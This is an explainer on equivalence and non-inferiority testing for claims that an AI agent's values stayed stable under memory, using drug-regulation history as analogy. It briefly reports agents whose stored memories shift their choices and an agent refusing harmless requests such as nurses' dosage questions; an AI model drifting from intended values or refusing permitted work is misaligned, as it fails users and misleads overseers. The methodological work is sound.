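# Equivalence testing for claims that an AI agent's values stayed stable

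## Why finding no drift does not show that values stayed stable

Equivalence testing is a branch of statistics for showing that two quantities differ by less than a stated amount. It comes from pharmacology, where researchers sometimes want to show that a new, cheaper drug works as well as an existing one (Lakens, *Equivalence Tests*, 2017). An ordinary significance test cannot show this, because it can only detect a difference or fail to detect one. The same problem now arises for people who build or study AI agents and want to know whether an agent's values stay stable as it works. It is easy to mistake a failure to find change for proof that nothing changed.

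### Agents, memory and values

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model writes text that may include a command to a tool such as a web browser. Software runs the command and adds the result to what the model reads next. This repeats until the job is finished. *Memorix* (2026), a paper on managing memory for agents, uses "agent memory" for the state that survives from one turn or session to the next. Much of this memory consists of ordinary files. The software loads some of them, such as a file of standing rules, before work begins, and others only when the agent opens them. A survey, *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), distinguishes working memory, which serves a single job, from factual memory, which holds knowledge gained from users and the environment, and experiential memory, which improves problem-solving from task to task. The text that shapes an agent's behaviour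 can therefore change while the underlying model stays the same.

Researchers cannot read an agent's values directly, so they score something observable. They may use its answers to a questionnaire written for humans, the share of its answers to a fixed set of probe questions that match what its developer intended, or its choices during a task. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured choices. They stored personal preferences such as impatience or thrift in agents' memories, then gave the agents tasks to which those preferences did not apply. In all eight models, the stored preferences worsened the settings that agents chose for their tools, at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. Memory can therefore change an agent's choices substantially, so stability is not a safe default assumption.

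"Drift" here means a change, over time or after a modification, in how an agent scores or acts on a fixed measure of its values. The amount of drift found depends on the starting point used for comparison. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, gave about 1,200 simulated people value profiles drawn from answers to the World Values Survey, an international poll. Each simulated person held about six conversations, with a memory that the software updated after every one, and another language model judged their values from the dialogue. Under the stricter of two scoring rules, only 1.9% to 6.4% of them, depending on the model, had drifted from the values they expressed in their first two conversations. But fewer than half had expressed their assigned profile to begin with. In one model, the share of personas in the "traditional and survival-oriented" group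 rose from 10.3% in the assigned profiles to 39.2% at the end.

A claim that values stayed stable therefore means that the change on a particular measure, from a given baseline and over a given period or modification, was small. Most of the difficulty is in defining "small". The claim also does not automatically extend to other measures, since, as Atif and colleagues note, earlier work has found that models can state one value and choose by another.

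### A fall of three points

Suppose a developer asks an agent probe questions before and after it works for a month with memory. The share of aligned answers, meaning those that match what the developer intended, falls from 80% to 77%. With about 210 independent answers from each occasion, the three-point fall has a standard error of 4 points. The standard error is how far chance alone would typically move the estimate from the true value if the developer repeated the study many times.

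The usual test starts from the assumption that the true drift is zero, called the null hypothesis. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the observed one if the null hypothesis and the analysis's other assumptions hold. A fall of 3 with a standard error of 4 gives a p-value of about 0.45, which means that nearly half of all such studies of an unchanged agent would show a gap at least this large in one direction or the other. Researchers conventionally call a result "significant" when its p-value is 0.05 or less, so this one is "not significant".

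This result does not show that the agent's values were stable, because the 95% confidence interval for the drift runs from about −11 to +5 points. A 95% confidence interval contains every value of the true drift that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject, and across many valid studies 95% of such intervals contain the true value. This interval includes zero drift, but it also includes a fall of ten points, which most people would call a serious decline.

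The observed fall of 3 points is as far from 6 as it is from zero, so a test of the hypothesis that values fell by 6 points gives the same p-value, 0.45, as a test of no change. The data fit both hypotheses equally well. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a large p-value counts in favour of a hypothesis only relative to rivals with smaller p-values.

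*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) illustrates the mistake of treating a nonsignificant result as evidence of no difference. It describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which gave them a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference that the doctors cared about was real. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

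Researchers still often make this mistake despite thirty years of such warnings. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 articles and estimated that between 76% and 85% of psychology articles that discuss a nonsignificant finding treat it as showing no effect. None of the 599 stated the smallest effect of interest. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 surveys with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings of p-values and confidence intervals in every group, including people with substantial statistical training.

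### Why weak tests pay

A study's power is its chance of reaching its intended conclusion when the true change has a given size. If the agent's aligned answers had fallen by 5 points, the developer's study would have had a power of about 24% to detect the drop. It would have reported "no significant drift" roughly three times in four.

Smaller studies are even more likely to miss real drift, which favors anyone hoping to report stability. With 50 answers on each occasion instead of 210, a study would miss a true fall from 80% to 70% nearly four times in five. Grading errors also hide drift. If the grader who marks answers as aligned or not gets a fifth of them wrong at random, a true ten-point fall shrinks to an apparent six.

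Measuring more carefully makes the same observed difference more likely to count as drift. Greenland and colleagues compare two trials that both observe a difference of 3. With a standard error of 2 the p-value is 0.13, and with a standard error of 1 it is 0.003. The developer would need about 840 answers per occasion to reach the first standard error and 3,400 to reach the second. So a developer who stops at 210 answers can report no significant drift, while a competitor who collects sixteen times as many and observes the same three-point fall has to report drift. This can happen without bad faith, because "no significant drift" is the welcome answer and smaller, cheaper studies give it more often. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls alignment an "evidence-of-absence problem", and a test that passes an agent whenever the evidence is thin puts the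 burden of proof in the wrong place.

Counting how many small studies found a significant effect can miss an effect that their pooled data would show. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs given after heart attacks. Only five had significant results on their own, but together the trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths. The nonsignificant results long delayed recognition of the treatment's value. Similarly, half a dozen small evaluations of an agent could each find no drift even if their pooled data would show a decline.

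A null result from a large study is much better evidence of stability than one from a small study, but even high power does not make it sufficient. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) rightly ties what a clean safety result can support to the power of the test. Suppose a study has 90% power to detect a five-point fall, which requires a standard error of about 1.5, and observes a fall of 2.9 points. The p-value for zero drift is 0.06, so the result is "not significant", but the p-value for a five-point fall is 0.17. The observed fall is closer to the decline the study was designed to detect than to no change. To support a claim of stability, the developer needs to test the five-point fall directly.

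### Four possible findings

That test requires a margin, which is the largest drift the researchers would still treat as unimportant. They set it before they see the data. This example uses a margin of 5 points in either direction. A study can then end in four ways, depending on where its interval lies relative to zero and the margin.

| Finding | Estimated drift (standard error) | 95% interval, in points |
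|---|---|---|
| Drift shown, and large enough to matter | −12 (2) | −15.9 to −8.1 |
| Drift shown, but too small to matter | −2 (0.8) | −3.6 to −0.4 |
| Stability within the margin shown | −0.5 (2) | −4.4 to +3.4 |
| Inconclusive | −3 (4) | −10.8 to +4.8 |

The developer's study belongs in the last row. An ordinary significance test does not distinguish it from the row above, because both intervals include zero. Treating the two results as the same is the absence-of-evidence error. The standard equivalence test, known as two one-sided tests, compares the slightly narrower 90% interval with the margin, but gives the same verdicts for this table. Some cases are borderline. For example, an interval from −9 to −1 shows that drift happened, but not whether it was large enough to matter.

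More data usually resolves the case in the last row. In an example from the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, two groups of 15 people differ in mood by 0.32 of a scale point, the margin is half a point, and the result is inconclusive. With 200 people in each group and the same observed difference, the test finds a real difference that is too small to matter.

Two scores can pass as equivalent even when a separate test detects a difference between them. *NOLLI* (2026) compared twelve AI models' scores on a set of puzzles in English and Korean, with a margin of 10 percentage points. Each model's two scores passed as equivalent, but for four models a separate test also detected a difference, of at most 4.8 points.

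One repeated audit comes close to filling the whole table. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university, and asked again a year later, with 5,400 calls each time. This was a model without memory, but the logic is the same. Facchini measured each bias in standard deviations and tried a margin of 0.20:

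- The advantage of founders from elite universities shrank by 0.10, with an interval from −0.17 to −0.03. It changed, by less than the margin.
- The advantage of female founders moved by 0.05, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.12. It was stable within the margin.
- For Kurdish names, relative to White American ones, the change was −0.11, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.01, which settles nothing.
- The advantage of French names fell by 0.30, with an interval from −0.42 to −0.19. That is clear drift, and nearly all of the interval lies beyond the margin.

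These verdicts treat every call as a separate observation. When Facchini used the 36 founder names as the units of analysis instead, no single change remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Facchini also acknowledges choosing the margin after the fact. With a margin of 0.10, none of the nine biases in the audit would have counted as stable.

### Why zero is out of reach

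No study can avoid the argument over margins by showing that drift was exactly zero. Every finite sample leaves an interval with some width, so an interval that contains zero also contains other values. Even if the developer collected 100,000 answers on each occasion and observed no change, the interval would still extend about a third of a point on either side of zero.

Drift is also unlikely to be exactly zero. An agent that starts work with a month of notes reads different text from one that starts without them, so its chance of giving an aligned answer will almost certainly differ at least slightly. A large enough study will find that difference. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, ran into this problem. It had more than eleven thousand paired trials, enough to detect a departure from chance far too small to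 matter. If the standard for stability is "no significant drift", almost any agent will tend to pass in a small study and will fail in a large enough one.

The same study shows a useful way to report a result when the right margin is in dispute, which is to give the smallest margin at which the equivalence test would pass. For the developer's three-point fall with a standard error of 4, that margin is about 9.6 points at the usual 5% error rate, so the data support the claim "stable to within 9.6 points". Whether that is reassuring depends on what else an agent does differently when it gives nine fewer aligned answers in every hundred, which no statistical procedure can determine.

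## Generic drugs and the two one-sided tests

Drug regulators faced this problem decades ago. A company that sells a cheaper copy of a drug has to show that the copy acts in the body like the original. If finding no difference were enough, the company would benefit from running a small, noisy study. The equivalence test in common use today came out of the long debate over what these companies should have to prove.

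### The right dose, the wrong amount in the blood

When American lawmakers began calling for doctors to prescribe generic drugs in the 1950s and 1960s, nobody had a clear way to check that a generic would work like the brand-name original. *Comparing Generic Drug Markets in Europe and the United States* describes a 1967 scandal over generic versions of the antibiotic chloramphenicol. Some patients who took them had no trace of the drug in their blood, because some manufacturers used a coating that kept it from dissolving. A few years later, there were reports of poisonings from digoxin, a heart drug. According to the review *Bioequivalence*, a British company had accidentally increased how much digoxin reached the blood when it changed its manufacturing process.

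A tablet could contain the right dose and still deliver too little or too much, so regulators needed evidence about bioavailability, meaning how much of a drug reaches the blood and how fast. *Individualizing therapy* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) commissioned five outside committees to advise it between 1967 and 1975, and that its requirements for bioequivalence, or sufficiently similar bioavailability, took effect in 1977. In the usual study, healthy volunteers take the generic and the original on separate occasions, in random order. Researchers measure the drug in their blood over time and compare the two products on total exposure and peak concentration. The averages never match exactly, so someone has to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

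Hodges and Lehmann (1954), in *Testing the Approximate Validity of Statistical Hypotheses*, distinguished statistical significance from what they called material significance, and showed how to test whether two averages differ by more than a stated amount. The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* credits them with the idea of setting that amount at "the smallest difference of practical interest". But their test started from the assumption that the difference was no larger than this. A study too weak to detect a larger difference would fail to reject that assumption, and the two products would pass as alike.

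### The power approach

Before the two one-sided tests, drug companies for years used a cruder method called the "power approach". Helmut Schütz (2019), writing on a forum for bioequivalence specialists, traces it to an FDA workshop in December 1971. A generic passed if the study found no significant difference from the original at the 0.05 level and had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference big enough to matter, commonly 20% of the original's average.

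The argument for the power requirement sounds reasonable. If the products had differed by 20%, the study would probably have found a difference. It found none, so they do not differ by 20%. People make the same argument when they defend a finding of "no significant drift" by citing their study's power. The requirement does exclude the worst studies, including the developer's, which collected 210 answers per occasion and had only 24% power to detect a five-point fall.

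In *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987), the FDA statistician Schuirmann worked out exactly which results would pass. The paper's example is a study of about twelve volunteers with a margin of 20 units. If the observed difference is 10 units and the standard error is 6, the difference is not significant and the estimated power is just high enough, so the generic passes under the power approach. If the standard error is 2, the same difference is highly significant and the generic fails. Yet only the more precise study rules out a difference of 20, since its 90% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 14, while the noisier study's interval reaches nearly 21.

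The better the data, the closer to zero the observed difference must be to pass, and with perfect data only a difference of exactly zero would pass. Likewise, the agent whose aligned answers fell by 3 points would fail with 3,400 answers per occasion but pass with about 1,170, which give 84% power to detect a 5-point fall.

Schuirmann also calculated how often the power approach would pass a generic that truly differed from the original by the full margin. This risk depended on the precision of the study, which nobody knows beforehand. Many users thought the risk was 5%, because they tested at the 0.05 level, and others thought it was 20%, because they required 80% power. At worst, the risk was 6% for a study of about twelve volunteers and 12% for one of about a hundred, and it would approach 20% in still larger studies. In very precise studies it fell almost to zero, but so did the chance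 of passing many equivalent generics. In one such case, a generic whose true difference was 60% of the margin would almost never pass, although it was equivalent by the regulator's definition.

### Two tests against two margins

Schuirmann favoured two one-sided tests (TOST), a method that starts from the assumption that the products are *not* equivalent. With a margin of 5 points in either direction, the method applies to the agent as follows.

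1. State two null hypotheses. The lower one is that the true drift is −5 points or worse. The upper one is that it is +5 points or more.
2. Measure how far the estimate lies inside each margin, in standard errors. For the lower margin this is (estimate + 5) / standard error, and for the upper margin it is (5 − estimate) / standard error.
3. Convert each result to a one-sided p-value, which is the probability of an estimate at least that far inside the margin if the true drift sat exactly on it.
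4. Claim stability only if both p-values are 0.05 or less. In practice researchers need to look only at the larger one.

With large samples, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a distance of 1.645 standard errors. Small samples need a slightly greater distance. This is how the test works out for an observed fall of 3 points in a smaller and a larger study:

| | 210 answers per occasion | 3,400 answers per occasion |
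|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 4 | 1 |
| Test against −5 | 2/4 = 0.5, p = 0.31 | 2/1 = 2, p = 0.02 |
| Test against +5 | 8/4 = 2, p = 0.02 | 8/1 = 8, p < 0.001 |
| 90% interval | −9.6 to +3.6 | −4.6 to −1.4 |
| Ordinary test against zero | p = 0.45 | p = 0.003 |
| Conclusion | Inconclusive | Drift detected, but within the margin |

The smaller study rules out a rise of 5 points but not a fall of 5 points, so it does not support a claim of stability. The larger study rules out both, but it also shows that the agent changed, which the developer has to report. An agent that passes TOST would still pass if a larger study observed the same drift, whereas an agent that passes under the power approach could then fail.

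Researchers who run two tests usually have to make each one stricter, because a second test adds another chance of a false finding. *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance* (Isager and Fitzgerald, 2024) explains that TOST needs no such correction because both tests have to succeed. Suppose that the agent's true drift is −5 points, the lower margin. The developer can wrongly claim stability only if the lower null hypothesis is rejected, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Rejecting the upper null hypothesis is not an error in this case, because the true drift cannot be at both margins at once, and requiring this second rejection can only reduce the risk of a false claim.

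The same arithmetic explains the match with the 90% interval. The lower test succeeds when the estimate minus 1.645 standard errors is above −5, and the upper test succeeds when the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors is below +5. Those two numbers are the ends of a 90% confidence interval, which leaves out 5% on each side, so the agent passes exactly when the whole interval lies between the margins. The risk of a false claim is still 5%, not 10%, because only one end of the interval can be wrong at a time. The earlier claim "stable to within 9.6 points" came from the low end of the smaller study's interval, −9.6.

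Some studies are too imprecise to pass, whatever they find. If the standard error is more than about 3 points, the 90% interval is wider than the 10 points between the margins. The developer who collected 210 answers could not have shown stability to within 5 points, even if the score had not moved; a pass would have been possible only with about 350 answers per occasion.

Some alternatives to TOST are more lenient. In a test proposed by Hauck and Anderson, the p-value for equivalence is roughly the difference between the two one-sided p-values. Schuirmann pointed out that a study with one-sided p-values of 0.44 and 0.40, far from significant against either margin, would then pass with a p-value of 0.04. If a developer asked the agent five questions before and five after, and it gave four aligned answers each time, the two p-values would be equal, and their difference of zero would absurdly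 count as overwhelming evidence of stability. Schuirmann conceded that Hauck and Anderson's test had advantages for moderately imprecise studies, where TOST is stricter than it needs to be, but insisted that an inadequate study should have no chance of showing equivalence.

### The 80% to 125% rule

The FDA adopted two one-sided tests in its July 1992 guidance. Its *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2001) restated the rule that the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's average to the original's should normally lie between 80% and 125%. In a 2022 draft revision, the FDA kept these limits and asked companies to plan for at least 80% power. It issued the final version in May 2026, with fuller advice on outliers, sample sizes and drugs whose blood levels vary widely.

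The limits are 80% and 125%, rather than 80% and 120%, because researchers analyse the logarithms of the blood measurements. The natural logarithms of 0.80 and 1.25 are −0.223 and +0.223, so the margins are equally far from zero. The conclusion is the same whichever product is the numerator of the ratio, since 100/80 is 125%.

Researchers use logarithms for two main reasons. First, an FDA advisory committee recommended in 1991 that they compare products by their ratio, and a difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio. Second, logarithms cancel out differences between people in clearance, which measures how quickly the body removes a drug. A person's total exposure equals the amount absorbed divided by clearance, so someone with half the usual clearance gets double the exposure from both products. On the original scale, this doubles the gap between the products for that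 person. Taking logarithms turns the doubling into a constant added to both results, which cancels when researchers subtract one from the other.

The limits don't allow generics to differ from the original by 20%, because the whole interval has to fit between them, so the observed ratio must be well inside. In a study of 24 volunteers with fairly typical variation from one occasion to the next (a standard deviation of 0.23 on the log scale), the observed ratio would have to be between about 90% and 112%.

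The FDA based these limits on clinical judgment rather than statistics, having decided that it should keep a product outside this range off the market. Regulators may narrow the range to 90% to 111% for drugs whose effective dose is close to a harmful one, according to *Individualizing therapy*. Schuirmann wrote that experts in medicine and biopharmaceutics should set the margin, "not … the statistician!"

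The FDA's percentages would be a poor substitute for that judgment in another field. Suppose that an agent's answers were 80% aligned and 20% misaligned at the start. If the developer applied the 80% limit to the aligned answers, they could fall to 64%, a drop of 16 points. If the developer instead applied the 125% limit to the misaligned answers, they could rise only to 25%, a drop of 5 points in aligned answers. The first margin is more than three times as wide as the second, although both describe the same behaviour.

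The usual rule also compares only averages. The 2001 guidance introduced "population bioequivalence", which also compares how much blood levels vary with each product, although the FDA now uses it mainly for laboratory studies. An agent could keep the same average score while its scores varied much more from run to run, and a test of the average would not detect this.

### How many observations a claim of stability needs

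A strict test fails many good products when studies are small. Schuirmann calculated that if the standard error is half the margin, two identical products will pass just under a quarter of the time. A developer with about 500 answers per occasion and a margin of 5 points would be in nearly the same position, and would usually fail to show that an unchanged agent was stable.

The required sample size follows from two distances. To pass, the estimate has to be at least 1.645 standard errors inside both margins. Even if the true drift is zero, the estimate will vary by chance, and 80% of the time it will fall within 1.282 standard errors of zero. For a power of 80%, the margin therefore has to be at least 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.927 standard errors wide on each side. When researchers compare two groups of *n* independent observations, the standard error is sd × √(2/*n*), where sd is the standard deviation,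 a measure of how widely single observations spread around their average. Setting the margin equal to 2.927 of these standard errors and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2 × (sd / margin)² × (1.645 + 1.282)²

or about 17 × (sd / margin)² in each group. Halving the margin quadruples the sample. Lakens tabulates the results for a true drift of zero, which appear in the middle column below.

| Margin, in standard deviations | Observations per group if true drift is zero | Observations per group if true drift is half the margin |
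|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69 | 198 |
| 0.2 | 429 | 1,237 |
| 0.1 | 1,713 | 4,947 |

The last column matters because true drift is unlikely to be exactly zero. If it is half the margin, the distance from the true drift to the nearer limit is also half the margin. Nearly all failures to show stability will then happen at that limit, so the 1.282 drops to 0.842, but the halved distance has to cover 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors. The sample therefore has to be about 2.9 times as large. A developer who planned for zero drift would have a 43% chance of showing stability instead of 80%, even though the agent was stable by the agreed definition. The required sample grows without bound as the true drift approaches the margin.

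The FDA's sample-size tables for the usual rule assume a true difference of about 5% between the products. In the simplest design, a study with 80% power then needs 12 volunteers if the standard deviation between occasions is 0.15 on the log scale, 40 if it is 0.30, and 108 if it is 0.50.

Each of the agent's answers is either aligned or not. If 80% are aligned, the standard deviation is 40 points, eight times the 5-point margin. The formula then gives about 1,100 answers per occasion if the true drift is zero and about 3,200 if it is 2.5 points. Drug studies use far fewer people, and Shen, Russek-Cohen and Slud (2014) note in *Exact calculation of power and sample size in bioequivalence studies* that most have under 60. They can be this small because the margin is often about as large as the standard deviation, and because each volunteer takes both products, which removes the differences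 between people from the comparison.

A developer can get that second advantage by asking the same questions before and after. The number of questions this saves depends on how strongly the two answers to each question are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, asking about 550 questions twice would give about the same precision as asking 1,100 different questions on each occasion. All of these figures are for independent observations, and many answers from one agent with a single memory may not be independent.

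### Three-sided testing

TOST can show that drift is small, but failing it does not show that drift is large. Adding an ordinary test against zero does not solve this problem, because an agent can fail TOST and show a real change that is still smaller than the margin.

Three-sided testing, which Goeman, Solari and Stijnen developed for medical statistics in 2010, covers these cases in one procedure. Isager and Fitzgerald present it as a general replacement for TOST. Researchers simultaneously test whether the true drift is below the lower margin, between the margins or above the upper margin. If the 90% interval lies entirely between the margins, they conclude that any drift is too small to matter. If the 95% interval lies entirely beyond one margin, they conclude that drift in that direction is large enough to matter. If neither condition is met, the result is inconclusive.

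Claims of large drift require the wider interval because an agent whose true drift is small could wrongly appear to have become much worse or much better. The 5% risk of error must be split evenly between those two mistakes. The test for stability keeps its full 5%, and adding the other two tests does not reduce power. Isager and Fitzgerald still recommend also running an ordinary test against zero, since three-sided testing does not distinguish a small real change from no detectable change.

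The procedure also guards against overstating drift. In Facchini's audit of startup investments, the advantage of French names clearly shrank, but the 95% interval for the change extends just inside the 0.20 margin, so the data do not quite show that the change was large enough to matter.

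## Diabetes drugs and heart risk: showing that harm has not risen too far

A generic drug has to meet both an upper and a lower limit, because a tablet that delivers too much can do as much damage as one that delivers too little. For many side effects, only an increase matters. In 2008 the FDA asked makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out a large rise in heart risk. It set no limit on how far the risk could fall, since preventing heart attacks is no reason to reject a drug.

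### What prompted the rule

The FDA approves diabetes drugs for lowering blood sugar, which reduces damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Lower blood sugar does not guarantee fewer heart attacks, and cardiovascular disease is the leading cause of death among people with diabetes. An FDA background document (2018) lists the findings that caused alarm. In a trial reported in 1970, patients who took tolbutamide died of cardiovascular causes about two and a half times as often as patients on diet alone. In the trials of muraglitazar, 1.47% of patients on the drug died or had a heart attack or stroke, against 0.67% of the comparison patients. A 2007 analysis of 42 trials suggested that rosiglitazone, which doctors were already prescribing, raised the risk of a heart attack by 43%.

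The trials companies ran to win approval could easily have missed such effects. They were short, enrolled patients at fairly low risk and relied on each investigator to report heart problems. The trials behind the original application for the drug alogliptin recorded 18 cardiovascular events among 4,702 patients. Even if those events had split evenly between two equal groups, the 95% confidence interval would have included a risk two and a half times as high in the drug group as in the comparison group.

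### One bound instead of two

Companies usually compare heart risk by a hazard ratio. The hazard is the rate at which patients who have not yet had an event, such as a heart attack, go on to have one. If that rate is 3.9% a year with a drug and 3% a year with a placebo, the hazard ratio is 1.3, and the drug group has about 9 extra events a year for every 1,000 patients. At the same placebo rate, a ratio of 1.8 would mean about 24 extra events. The standard calculation assumes the ratio stays the same throughout the trial. If it changes, the result is a kind of average.

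The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), a guidance document for companies, set out the rule. Before approval, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio had to be below 1.8. If it fell between 1.3 and 1.8, the company could sell the drug but would generally have to run a further trial to show that the upper end was below 1.3. If it was below 1.3, the company usually needed no further trial. The looser limit let a drug reach patients while the company gathered the evidence needed to meet the stricter one. Most members of the FDA's advisory panel had favoured a limit between 1.2 and 1.4.

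This is a non-inferiority test. Its null hypothesis is that the drug raises risk by at least the margin, and the company has to reject it. The test resembles the harm side of the two one-sided tests, but the FDA set a stricter error rate. The upper end of a 95% interval falls below the true value 2.5% of the time, so a drug that raised risk by exactly the margin would pass 2.5% of the time, compared with 5% under the rule for generics.

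Yanoff (2018), in *History of the 2008 Cardiovascular Guidance*, an FDA presentation to the advisory panel, gave these examples, each with 611 events in all:

| Events with the drug and the comparator | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Test against no difference | Test against 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 265 and 346 | 0.77 (0.66 to 0.89) | Lower risk | Pass |
| 316 and 295 | 1.07 (0.92 to 1.25) | Not significant | Pass |
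| 326 and 285 | 1.14 (0.98 to 1.33) | Not significant | Fail |

An ordinary significance test cannot distinguish between the last two drugs. A drug can also pass while showing a real rise in risk. Under the FDA's guidance, an estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end of the interval were below 1.8. The interval would then run from about 1.25 to 1.8, so the data would show harm, leaving only its size uncertain.

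Semaglutide shows why a lower limit would make no sense here. In its trial before approval, the hazard ratio was 0.74, with a confidence interval from 0.58 to 0.95. The drug would have failed an equivalence test with limits of 1.3 and its reciprocal, 0.77, because it reduced heart risk too much.

### When a claim about values may use one bound

A developer can use the same test to claim that the share of an agent's answers that are aligned has not fallen by 5 percentage points or more. This requires fewer answers than showing equivalence. If 80% of answers are aligned and true drift is zero, the test needs about 790 answers per occasion for 80% power at the 5% error rate, compared with about 1,100 for the two one-sided tests used to show equivalence.

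The saving is legitimate only if the claim is "no worse" and a higher score can do no harm. Refusal rates often fail the second condition. An agent that refuses more requests after a month of work may have stopped answering nurses who ask about maximum doses, even if it looks safer. A developer who tests the overall refusal rate therefore needs a margin on each side, though the two can differ in size. It is usually more informative to test separately that refusals of harmful requests have not fallen too far and that refusals of harmless ones have not risen too far. Each test needs one bound, and the agent has to pass both.

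For some traits, a change in either direction can be harmful. An agent that manages money can become too reckless or too timid, and one that advises people can defer to them too much or too little. Tests of these traits need both an upper and a lower bound from the start.

A claim that an agent's values stayed *stable* has to rule out large changes in either direction. An agent whose aligned answers rose by 12 points would easily pass a non-inferiority test, which checks only that it didn't get much worse, but its behaviour changed, and the developer may not know why. A draft guideline from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) lists "non-inferiority of risk profiles" and "therapeutic equivalence" as separate aims. A developer has to choose between them before seeing the data, because otherwise a developer whose agent became more cautious could decide afterwards that only recklessness had mattered.

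### Why the trials needed thousands of patients

In a trial of this kind, precision depends on the number of events. With two groups of equal size, the standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio is about 2/√*D*, where *D* is the total number of events in both groups. To pass, the estimated logarithm has to be at least 1.96 standard errors below the logarithm of the margin. If the drug has no effect, chance will push the estimate more than 1.28 standard errors above zero only 10% of the time. For 90% power, the distance from zero to the margin therefore has to cover both amounts:

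ln(margin) = (1.96 + 1.28) × 2/√*D*

Solving for *D* gives

*D* = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln margin)²

The logarithm of 1.8 is 0.588, which gives about 122 events. The logarithm of 1.3 is 0.262, which gives about 611 events. For generics, the same 1.28 standard errors gave only 80% power, because an estimate could fail by being too high or too low.

Yanoff also converted events into patient-years (the number of patients multiplied by the years of follow-up), assuming that 3% of patients have an event each year.

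| Hazard ratio to rule out | Events for 90% power | Highest estimate that passes | Patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 122 | 1.26 | 4,067 |
| 1.5 | 256 | 1.17 | 8,533 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 1.11 | 20,367 |
| 1.1 | 4,627 | 1.04 | 154,233 |

Ruling out 1.3 would take about 10,000 patients followed for two years. If only 1% had an event each year, it would take about 30,000. This is one reason the FDA asked companies to enrol older and sicker patients, who were also more like the eventual users of the drugs.

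These figures assume a harmless drug. A drug that truly raised risk by 15%, about half the margin, would pass a 611-event trial only about a third of the time. Companies could protect themselves against bad luck by collecting more events than the minimum. Semaglutide's trial was due to run until at least 122 events had occurred and every patient had been followed for two years. It enrolled 3,297 patients and recorded 254 events.

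### Saxagliptin: a flat total and more heart failure

*Saxagliptin and Cardiovascular Outcomes in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (Scirica, Bhatt and colleagues, 2013) reports the results of the SAVOR-TIMI 53 trial. The trial tested saxagliptin, a drug already on sale, in 16,492 patients at 788 sites in 26 countries. Half of the patients were followed for at least 2.1 years. The main outcome combined cardiovascular death, heart attack and ischemic stroke (caused by a blocked artery). It occurred in 613 patients taking saxagliptin and 609 taking a placebo. The hazard ratio was 1.00, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.12, so the upper end was well below the 1.3 limit.

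Yet 289 patients taking saxagliptin went to hospital with heart failure, compared with 228 taking the placebo. That was about 7 extra patients per 1,000 over two years. The hazard ratio was 1.27, with an interval from 1.07 to 1.51. Because the interval extends above 1.3, saxagliptin would have failed the 1.3 test if judged on this outcome alone.

The main outcome could not have revealed the problem, because it left out heart failure. A broader secondary outcome included it, along with hospital admissions for unstable angina (chest pain from poor blood flow to the heart) and procedures to reopen blocked arteries. This outcome also differed little between the groups, occurring in 1,059 patients taking saxagliptin and 1,034 taking the placebo, a hazard ratio of 1.02. Some of the increase in heart failure was offset because 36 fewer patients taking saxagliptin had an artery reopened. A combined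 outcome also counts each patient only once, so heart failure in someone who had already had a heart attack during the trial added nothing to the total.

The same thing can happen to an agent's score. Suppose an evaluation has equal numbers of questions on honesty, privacy, fairness, following instructions and avoiding harm. If the rate of aligned answers falls 12 points on honesty and rises 3 points on each of the other four topics, the total does not change. An equivalence test of the total would then pass with any margin, given enough data.

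To fix this, the developer can name the important components in advance and give each its own margin. If the developer claims stability only when every component passes, the tests need no correction for multiple testing, for the same reason that the two one-sided tests need none. But requiring every component to pass makes a stable agent more likely to fail. With five independent components and 80% power for each, a stable agent would pass all five only about a third of the time. To raise that to 80%, each test would need about 96% power.

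Looking through components after the fact brings the opposite risk, a false positive. Scirica and colleagues cautioned that the heart failure result could be one, since it was unexpected and they had tested many outcomes. A trial of alogliptin, which belongs to the same class of drugs, gave the result some support. In that trial, 3.9% of patients taking the drug and 3.3% of those taking the placebo went to hospital with heart failure. The hazard ratio was 1.19, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.58. The difference is not significant, but the interval includes an increase of 27% as well as no increase. The FDA (2016) added warnings about heart failure to the labels of both drugs.

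An overall ratio can also obscure changes in risk over time. According to the review *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*, the extra risk with saxagliptin had subsided by 10 to 11 months after patients entered the trial. The ratio of 1.27 therefore averages a higher early risk with a lower later one.

### How careless measurement can produce a pass

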